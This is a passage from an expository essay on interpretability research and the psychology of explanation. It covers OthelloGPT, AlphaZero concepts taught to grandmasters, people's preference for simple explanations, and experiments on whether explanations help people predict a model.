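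*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a search for a second copy of the board inside the network. The researchers removed the directions that the probes had found, then trained new linear probes. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, the rate expected from guessing among three labels, so there was no other linear copy, at least in the layer they tested.

However, the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty, although changing the network's internal board still changed its moves late in the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello and concluded that they also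 learned the board's layout.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People already had a word for what OthelloGPT represents. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also represent concepts that no player has named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such concepts and teach them to people.

They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something it had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with weaker lines that it had rejected. They assumed that a concept made the difference, and looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfied

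v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point of a rejected one. The concept had to be more strongly present throughout the chosen line than the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met the conditions, it favored those that used few of the activation's numbers.

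This produced many directions, some of which might apply to only one position. The researchers therefore filtered them in two steps:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions where the concept mattered, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to improve more than it did after training on unrelated positions. The requirement that the earlier version did not already know the concept removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
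- **Is it new to people?** They tried to reconstruct each direction from activations for 17,184 positions from human games, and then from the same number of positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remain after these steps. The second step shows that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, but it doesn't rule out that some player has had the idea.

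#### The results

Four grandmasters took part, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of solved puzzles in the table were calculated from the published percentages, assuming each phase had the same number of puzzles.

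| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four improved, but the fourth improved by only one puzzle, and the first gave 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty and quality may have varied.

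A larger problem is that the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, they might have come to expect slow or unusual moves and looked for those. The researchers controlled for this with the student network by also training it on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. They had no comparable control group of grandmasters, which would be hard to recruit.

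Results for individual concepts were also mixed. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. A grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's calculations and two of four new ones afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a certain square. AlphaZero first moved it forward to provoke a pawn move, which left a weakness AlphaZero could exploit later, and then retreated it to that square. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles for this concept but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

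Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, this would not show that AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves. But when the researchers tested their method on concepts that people had already named, amplifying a concept's direction helped the network solve puzzles on that theme. This makes it more plausible that the new directions also influence its play.

### New words or old ones

Schut and colleagues taught with examples because they had no names for the concepts they had found. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent such names. They start from the premise that people and machines use different concepts, and they expect the difference to grow as machines surpass people. Their best-known example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top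 players. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people have no word for.

A word is more practical than a long description because people can combine it with other words, and they keep using it only if it is general enough to be useful often and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues also think that new words would protect researchers from seeing human concepts where there are none. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that responded to the sentiment of a text and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new name would have been a reminder that what the neuron responds to probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

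The new words can also work in the other direction, from people to machines. Hewitt and colleagues added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. People could then use the word in instructions, for example to control the length of an answer. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) develops the same method. But people may not understand a word even if it reliably changes a model's answers, and Hewitt and colleagues agree that being able to refer to a concept is only a beginning.

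They also discuss the objection that existing words are enough, since people often extend their knowledge by combining things they already know. They reply that descriptions built from existing words may be possible but would be cumbersome, like doing without the word "house". The evidence from games supports the objection more than this reply suggests. OthelloGPT's representation became simple once researchers described it using the word "mine". Schut and colleagues related their new concepts to familiar ones such as space, recapture and king safety, and the grandmasters discussed AlphaZero's ideas in ordinary chess language. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the latest network in the Maia series, reports that many of the network's features correspond to forks, pins and other known tactics, while others were hard to interpret until the researchers looked at which squares activated them.

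Concepts that players already use are also easier to test. A program can decide whether any position contains a fork, so researchers can check a probe against labels that don't depend on the network. If researchers know a concept only as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, the network is the only source of labels, which makes it harder to discover that the concept was an artefact of the method.

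This is a good reason to start with familiar concepts, as long as researchers examine where those concepts fail. McGrath and colleagues did this for Stockfish's overall score by looking at the positions where their probe made the largest errors. They found 12 in which the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rule can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account. "Stockfish's score, but counting captures that are about to happen" describes the network better than "Stockfish's score" does, without requiring a new word.

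If the errors have a clear pattern that no such correction can describe, a new word becomes more useful. Researchers could test whether it helps by extending the experiment with grandmasters. One group would study examples of the new concept, another would get the best description of it in existing chess terms, and a third would study unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. If the first group predicted AlphaZero's moves best, the examples would have taught them something that the description in existing terms did not convey.

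## Which explanations people prefer

A player often finds one explanation of a move by AlphaZero more satisfying than another, even if both fit the game so far. Psychologists have studied which properties make an explanation satisfying. If people tend to prefer true explanations, interpretability researchers can use these properties to choose between explanations of a network. Otherwise, the properties are useful only for presenting an explanation that researchers have confirmed in some other way.

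### One disease or two

In an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, people read that a woman felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They rated pregnancy as a better explanation than the combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus. They may have preferred it because it is simpler, but as Lombrozo notes in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), they may also have thought it more probable, since three unrelated problems seldom occur together.

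Lombrozo separated simplicity from probability by inventing diseases whose frequencies she could set. Students played a doctor on the planet Zorg whose patient, Treda, had sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. The students chose the most satisfying explanation of Treda's symptoms.

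When participants didn't know how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. They may have been judging probability, since one disease is more likely than two if all three are about equally common. In the next experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. Suppose 50 of 750 aliens have Tritchet's syndrome, 268 have Morad's disease and 280 have a Humel infection. If the last two occur independently, about 13 percent of the aliens (268/750 × 280/750), or roughly 100, have both. That is twice as many as have Tritchet's syndrome, so a doctor who considered only probability would choose the two diseases.

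The table shows the results for five of the eight sets of frequencies, with 18 students in each. The last column shows the results of a later experiment, in which 108 other students watched test results for individual aliens instead of reading totals.

| Probability of the one disease against the two together | Chose one disease (totals) | Chose one disease (individual cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 96% |
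| 9 : 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 : 3 | 61% | not tested |
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo found that the students who read totals chose roughly as if they had combined the frequencies with a head start for the simpler explanation:

odds of choosing one disease = 4 × P(one disease) / P(both other diseases)

At 1 : 2, this gives 4 × 1/2 = 2, so two students should choose the single disease for every one who chooses the pair, which matches the 67 percent in the table. On this estimate, the pair had to be about four times as likely as the single disease before the students were evenly split. The factor of four is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. It describes the group, so individual students may have had much stronger or weaker preferences. The factor was smaller, about 2, when students saw individual cases.

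Most students could have worked out the probabilities, since 69 percent of those in the experiment with totals correctly solved a separate problem that required the same multiplication. Whether they solved it had little to do with which explanation they chose. But the preference for the single disease largely disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for another group. At 2 : 3, she told them that about 73 aliens had both diseases and 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, and only 17 percent chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving the number, had much less effect, and 46 percent still chose the single disease. People therefore seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they have no clear figure for the probability.

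The preference for a single disease also affected how students remembered the evidence. Those who had watched individual cases later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, the average estimate of the single disease's frequency was 19 percent among students who had chosen it and 8 percent among students who had chosen the pair. The true figure was about 7 percent. This error appeared only where the single disease was an unlikely explanation, so Lombrozo thinks the choice distorted the estimate and not the other way round. A researcher who settles early on one mechanism in a network could misremember the results in the same way. Writing down the predictions before running the experiment protects against this. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends such preregistration for exposing false feelings of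 understanding.

People do not always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. Their preference for simplicity was strongest in cases like Treda's, where either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. The Zorg results may therefore not apply to a network in which two mechanisms jointly produce one answer.

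### Contrasts and selected causes

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other, covering more than 250 publications. One of its main conclusions is that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. Miller calls the alternative that did not happen the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

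The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule for such questions, which Miller adopts. A good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. For example, the animal's six legs are enough to explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, even though its wings and eyes also matter to the label. An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon suggests that people follow something like this rule. Participants who described robots mentioned many features, while those who explained why the robots belonged to a category concentrated on the features that distinguished that category from others.

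Some philosophers doubt that every explanation involves a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber think people who are simply curious may want the whole chain of causes, and that contrasts matter mostly when something unexpected happens. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can deal with contrasts without special treatment. These objections concern what an explanation is, so people may find contrasts helpful even if the objections are right.

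Even when the question is clear, an event usually has far more causes than anyone mentions. Kahneman and Tversky told people a story in which Mr. Jones dies after a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version, Mr. Jones had taken an unusual route home. In another, he had taken his normal route but left work early. When asked how the accident could have been avoided, people changed the route more often in the first version and the early departure more often in the second. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but Miller mentions a diagram of its causes that contains over 20 events and 30 causes.

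When people explain an event, they tend to cite abnormal causes. Most would say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals, and few would mention the oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed oxygen too, but oxygen is present at every launch, so it does not explain why this shuttle exploded and others did not.

People also prefer explanations that cite intentions. In a study by Hilton and colleagues, ice on a road caused an accident. The ice came from water that someone had sprayed on purpose, water that someone had spilled unintentionally, or rain. People rated the deliberate act as the best explanation, although the ice caused the accident in the same way in all three cases. A similar preference could make people favor an account of a network's goals over an account of its learned associations, regardless of which is true.

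Leaving out too much can also make an explanation worse. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and complete they were. People liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often feel that they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation, then rated their understanding again.

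After trying to explain a mechanism, people rated their understanding of it lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies found the illusion in children and experts.

One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a wireless speaker. They probably want instructions rather than an account of radio waves. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake. They may be able to make a language model more cheerful by adding a direction to its activations without knowing how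 the model normally produces cheerfulness.

Explaining can create overconfidence as well as expose it. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, which Miller describes, some participants explained the categories they were learning while others only thought aloud. Those who explained were better at classifying cases that fit the general pattern but worse at classifying exceptions. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that psychologists can make a related error because simple explanations make them feel that they understand complex phenomena.

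Writing out a mechanism in full can keep interpretability researchers from overestimating how well they understand it. "The model carries the 1" may feel like an explanation until a researcher has to say which activations hold the carry, which later layer uses it, and what the model should answer if the carry changes.

### Ratings of reasoning text

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how people rate a reasoning text with how much it helps a model learn. They used questions about which facts in a person's life were true at the same time, and four kinds of text that led to the correct answer:

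- reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of this reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, given the reasoning and the answer
- correct solutions assembled by an algorithm that extracts the relevant facts

They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning led to the most accurate answers in three of the four models. In all four, the algorithm's solutions led to less accurate answers than the summaries and explanations did.

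One hundred people then rated the texts, 25 for each kind. Each person read five questions with answers and reasoning, and rated statements about the reasoning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated how demanding the task was.

| Statement or question | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithm's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step was easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
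| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, though they look like averages. In three of the four models, the text people liked least was the best training material, and the text they liked best was among the worst. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one text to work for both training and users, and should write explanations for users separately.

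DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is not necessarily more faithful than the texts people preferred. It may have been better training material because it was longer or contained more intermediate steps, and the experiment did not vary length and number of steps separately. Bhambri and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that a text has no major gaps and fits the facts in the question. A text can meet both conditions without describing how any model reached its answer.

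Participants read that the text explained how the model had arrived at its answer, and they also rated whether it helped them understand why the model had reached that conclusion. The solutions that an algorithm had assembled scored 4.86, and the explanations that GPT-4o-mini had written about another model's answer scored 4.29. People can therefore feel that they understand a model's reasons after reading a text that did not come from the model.

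The experiment used easy questions, raters without special expertise, and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Experts might value detours more when reading the reasoning behind a difficult proof.

### Explanatory virtues

If liking an explanation is weak evidence that it is correct, researchers need other ways to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups explained how the same model performed the same algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms.

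Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanatory values, the properties researchers look for in an explanation, from explanatory virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw the virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The table illustrates the main ones with a hypothetical claim that a network adds numbers by carrying digits.

| Virtue | Example |
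|---|---|
| Accuracy | The claim fits the answers the network has given so far |
| Precision | It predicts that a swap will change 95 to 85, and not only that the answer will change |
| Unification | The same carry explains both the network's errors and the results of swaps |
| Consistency | The claim does not contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It needs only a short description |
| Fruitfulness | Researchers developed it on two-digit sums, but it also predicts results for longer ones |
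| Falsifiability | Some results would show that it is wrong |
| Being hard to vary | Nobody can rescue it from a wrong prediction by adding an arbitrary exception |
| Lawfulness | It follows from a principle that holds for many networks |

Most of these have an obvious connection with truth. For instance, a false explanation is unlikely to make many precise predictions that turn out right, or to fit data its author had not seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require every explanation to be falsifiable and to identify a causal mechanism. Among explanations that meet both conditions, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

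Simplicity is harder to define. Lombrozo counted causes, but researchers can also count the bits needed to write an explanation, or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features. Measuring simplicity by the number of active features favored splitting features unnecessarily, and counting bits avoided this.

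They define being hard to vary with a formula that weighs fit against complexity. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity. Suppose the claim about carrying takes 20 bits to write down and gives the observed data a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. With logarithms to base 2, it scores −40 − 20 = −60. Adding an exception for a single awkward sum improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 12 bits to describe, which lowers the score to −69. Adding a second mechanism improves the fit by 30 bits and takes 15 to describe, which raises the score to −45. The formula therefore rejects the exception but favours the second mechanism, although both make the explanation more complicated.

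Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the virtues to assess methods. Circuit analysis, which looks for the components behind a particular behaviour, does well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study each circuit on its own. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's accuracy, have more of the virtues, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. A complete record of a network's calculations would be accurate and falsifiable but not simple, and changing one weight slightly would make little difference to it.

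Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely mainly on philosophical arguments to claim that these properties indicate truth. Researchers could test the claim by building networks with known mechanisms and checking whether explanations with more of these properties are more often correct.

### Is a preference evidence?

Of the qualities people prefer in explanations, simplicity has the strongest case as a guide to truth. If two causes are rare and independent, they occur together even more rarely, so an explanation that requires both starts with a low probability. Complicated explanations can also fit accidental features of the data and then fail on new cases. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may use simplicity as a cue to probabilities they are unsure of. Lombrozo's students mostly abandoned the simpler explanation once they knew how likely the two causes were to occur together, as we would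 expect if they had been using simplicity as a substitute for that information.

However, this justification depends on causes being rare, and Lombrozo deliberately chose several frequencies that made them common. At 1 : 10, more than 80 percent of the aliens had Morad's disease and more than 80 percent had a Humel infection, so having both was normal. Mechanisms in a network may be more like these common diseases. Training rewards correct predictions whether they come from one mechanism or several, and mechanisms that developed together during training may not be independent. Researchers would have to use networks they already understand to estimate how often several mechanisms contribute to one behaviour, because they can't infer this from people's preference for a single disease.

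The preferences for abnormal causes and for particular contrasts are weaker evidence of truth, because they change even when the facts stay the same. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine themselves as relatives of the truck driver instead of Mr. Jones, they more often imagined the driver acting differently, although the accident was the same. Asking about the same event with a different foil also calls for a different answer. The most likely explanation can also be unhelpful, as with the oxygen around Challenger.

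These preferences are better understood as requirements for how to present an explanation. Researchers first establish the causes, then select the ones that answer a particular person's question. A selective explanation can be entirely true as long as nobody mistakes it for a complete one. Miller warns that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might serve better than the true cause. Choosing that explanation would sacrifice faithfulness for plausibility.

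### What the two views predict about parallel mechanisms

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network uses mechanism A to reach an answer, and it may or may not also use mechanism B. Removing A, removing B and then removing both can distinguish three possibilities:

| How the network works | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | fails | still works | fails |
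| Either A or B is enough | still works | still works | fails |
| It needs both A and B | fails | fails | fails |

If simpler explanations are more likely to be true, the case in the first row should be the most common among networks for which a single mechanism seems a satisfying explanation. If simplicity is only a requirement for how explanations are presented, a satisfying explanation with one mechanism should be no more likely to survive these tests than an equally accurate explanation with two. Researchers have not run this comparison, but they could do so on networks with known mechanisms.

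For an individual network, the views differ mostly in the researcher's initial odds. Suppose the researcher, like Lombrozo's students, begins with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a single mechanism. Each new result has a probability of 80 percent if there is one mechanism and 95 percent if there are two. Each result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of two by 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.19, so nine independent results are enough to make two mechanisms more likely than one.

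The preference does more harm if it keeps the researcher from collecting those results. If they stop after removing A and seeing the network fail, they cannot tell the first row from the third. If the network still works without A, they may wrongly conclude that A does nothing, when it could be one of two mechanisms that are each sufficient. A researcher who treats simplicity only as a way to present results has no reason to stop after the first test.

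The other preferences affect which mechanism people hear about. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. Someone who asks why it answered 95 rather than 85 should hear about the estimate, because both numbers end in 5. If they ask why it didn't answer 94, the explanation should be about the last digit, because 94 and 95 are both close to the estimate. Each explanation is correct, but on its own would suggest that the model uses only one mechanism to add. Researchers can also use the two questions to choose an intervention, since changing the estimate should produce errors like 85 and changing the last digit should produce errors like 94.

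When either of two mechanisms is sufficient to produce an outcome, people may prefer an explanation that mentions neither. Miller gives the example of beetles that grow longer wings in certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. According to Lipton, people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, even if they know which mutation the beetle has. For a network, they might cite a word in the prompt that both mechanisms depend on. This would help a user who wants to know how to rephrase the prompt, but it would leave out the mechanism, which an interpretability researcher wants to know.

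A measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern, which Miller also describes, accounts for both mechanisms. It gives a cause a responsibility of 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that cause would prevent the effect. If only A matters, N is 0 and A has a responsibility of 1. If either A or B is enough, B must be removed before removing A makes a difference, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. Someone who knows both values can predict that the network will keep working when A fails, but someone who has only the simpler explanation that the network uses A cannot.

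## Whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers can measure how well an explanation helps people understand a network by asking them to predict what the network will do, instead of asking whether they find the explanation satisfying. This test is called forward simulation.

### What each test needs for comparison

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides forward simulation into three phases. Participants learn what the task is, then study examples of the model's inputs and outputs with explanations, and finally predict the outputs for new inputs. The last phase has no explanations because they could give away the answer. If an explanation ends with "so the review is positive", people can copy the prediction without understanding anything about the model.

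People also learn from the examples themselves, so the experiment needs a control group that sees the same examples without explanations. If 70 percent of predictions are right with explanations and 68 percent without them, the explanations helped very little, even if guessing would give only 50 percent.

General knowledge can have the same effect. Anyone who can add will predict that a model answers 95 to 36 + 59, whatever they have read about how it adds. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests explanations only on questions with no objectively right answer. For addition, researchers could ask people to predict the model's answers to sums it gets wrong, or the result of a swap. Even then, someone could predict accurately without understanding the model. Mills and colleagues note that a copy of the model's weights, offered as an "explanation", would allow perfect predictions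 but provide hardly any insight.

Researchers can also test whether explanations help people find the cause of an error. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers look for two faults in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In one, writing in a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's predictions towards lower-status jobs. Participants first saw only how much each component had contributed to the answer. Later they could also strengthen or suppress components and see how the answer changed.

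Seven of the eight participants identified the first fault, and all eight identified the second. But all eight corrected both errors, including participants who had not identified the fault or the component responsible. Correcting an error is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has found its cause. The natural baseline is how many people find the cause without the tool. The first phase partly provided this, but participants had more practice by the second phase, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing separate groups with and without the tool would avoid this problem, and including some cases without a fault would show how often people report causes that aren't there.

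For a single neuron or other unit, researchers can show people two inputs, such as pictures, and ask which one activates it more. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A control group that has seen no examples of what activates the unit is still useful, because people may do better than that just by choosing the more striking picture.

### Explanations of graded correctness

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested researchers' common assumption that more faithful explanations help people understand a model better. In the study, 200 university graduates predicted whether an AI would label a curve A or B.

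The researchers used no actual AI. They generated random curves of 200 points and added a bump 30 points long at a random place in each. The label was A if the bump was a peak and B if it was a valley. The bump was hard to spot because the random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap, made to look like an attribution map, highlighted the region that had supposedly determined the label.

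The researchers knew where the bump was, so they could control exactly how correct the heatmap was. They shifted the highlighted region sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the bump. At 70 percent, for example, it covered 21 points of the bump and 9 points beside it. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same at every level.

Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level. They practised on 20 curves and found out the right label after each, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout, but they did not reveal the label because the position of the bump was unrelated to it. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

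| Correctness of the heatmaps | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent correctness than at 100. The difference between 100 and 85 percent could be due to chance, but it could also be as large as 15 percentage points. Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more between 70 and 55 percent. They interpret this as a sign that understanding collapses below some threshold. However, people at 70 percent were already close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall further.

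The results for fully correct heatmaps show more clearly that people can see a correct explanation without understanding the pattern. In that group, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, which someone guessing would do less than 1 percent of the time. Many of the others did no better than chance. A correct heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant one label and a valley the other. Across all levels, 23 people described only the highlighting when asked about the pattern, and may not have considered the curve underneath.

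Of the 23 accurate predictors, only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two reported none. The other 11 may have learned to predict the labels without being able to say how, or they may have known the pattern but described it badly. Either way, researchers who had asked only for a description would have underestimated how well these people could predict the labels.

Participants' ratings were even less informative. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55 percent correctness, 37 percent still agreed, although that group's predictions were barely better than guessing. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly did not correlate with it otherwise.

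Every group in the experiment saw heatmaps, so the results cannot show whether the heatmaps were useless or drew people's attention away from the bump. The experiment also covered only one simple rule and one type of explanation. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Colin and colleagues that compared real attribution methods on images and found no clear link between measures of correctness and people's predictions. But the methods' maps also differed in appearance and complexity, which may have obscured a link.

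### Finding the steps that influenced a chain of thought

People's ratings of a reasoning text show whether they find it easy to follow. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can also tell which sentences influenced later ones.

They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 school-level maths problems. They then removed one earlier sentence from the chain of thought, kept all the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target sentence sₜ, an earlier sentence s_c influenced the target when

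M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) differ in meaning.

Here q is the problem and M gives the next sentence the model writes. The model always chose the most likely next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

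Eighty graduates each answered 50 questions based on these results. For each question, they saw the problem, the chain of thought up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began the next one with "So first, maybe I should find". Another marked sentence is a tempting choice because it restates the numbers in the problem.

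On average, people answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, and the best participant got 48 percent. Neither a scientific education nor familiarity with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to answer it correctly.

However, at least half of the people chose the same answer on half of the questions, so they were not simply guessing. But the most popular answers were right only 40 percent of the time. People scored 20.9 percent on the text by Qwen3, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8 percent on the text by DeepSeek-R1. Readers therefore seem to share an idea of how such a text fits together, but that idea often doesn't match the results of removing sentences.

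It is less clear that they misunderstand how the model solves the problem. The 60 metres appear in both the problem and the chain of thought, so the model can still use the number after one mention is removed. Dalton had the same difficulty with written carries, which the model could apparently recover from either of two statements. A sentence such as "let me break this down" may affect only the order of what the model writes. And if two possible next sentences are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can replace one with the other.

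A better test of which facts the model uses would remove every mention of a fact at once and measure the effect on the final answer. People might predict those results much more accurately. Levy and colleagues' recommendation that researchers investigate reasoning texts rather than take them at face value would still hold, because a reader who follows the text in the usual way would mispredict the effect of removing a sentence.

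### People as interpreters of neurons

Interpretability researchers often study a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the pattern can depend on which dataset the inputs come from.

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, responded to different things in different collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, it responded most to ones about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded to ones about historical events that began with a date. In novels, it responded to people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who had seen only one of these collections would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron that didn't fit the other two.

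To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the sentences furthest along a random direction in the activations, and the rest contained sentences picked at random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern |
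|---|---|
| Most activated a neuron | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The neurons look highly meaningful when random sentences are the baseline, but random directions look just as meaningful. Finding a pattern is therefore not evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest in any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the activations, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little in common with those in another. They therefore recommend testing an explanation on several datasets.

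#### Scoring written explanations

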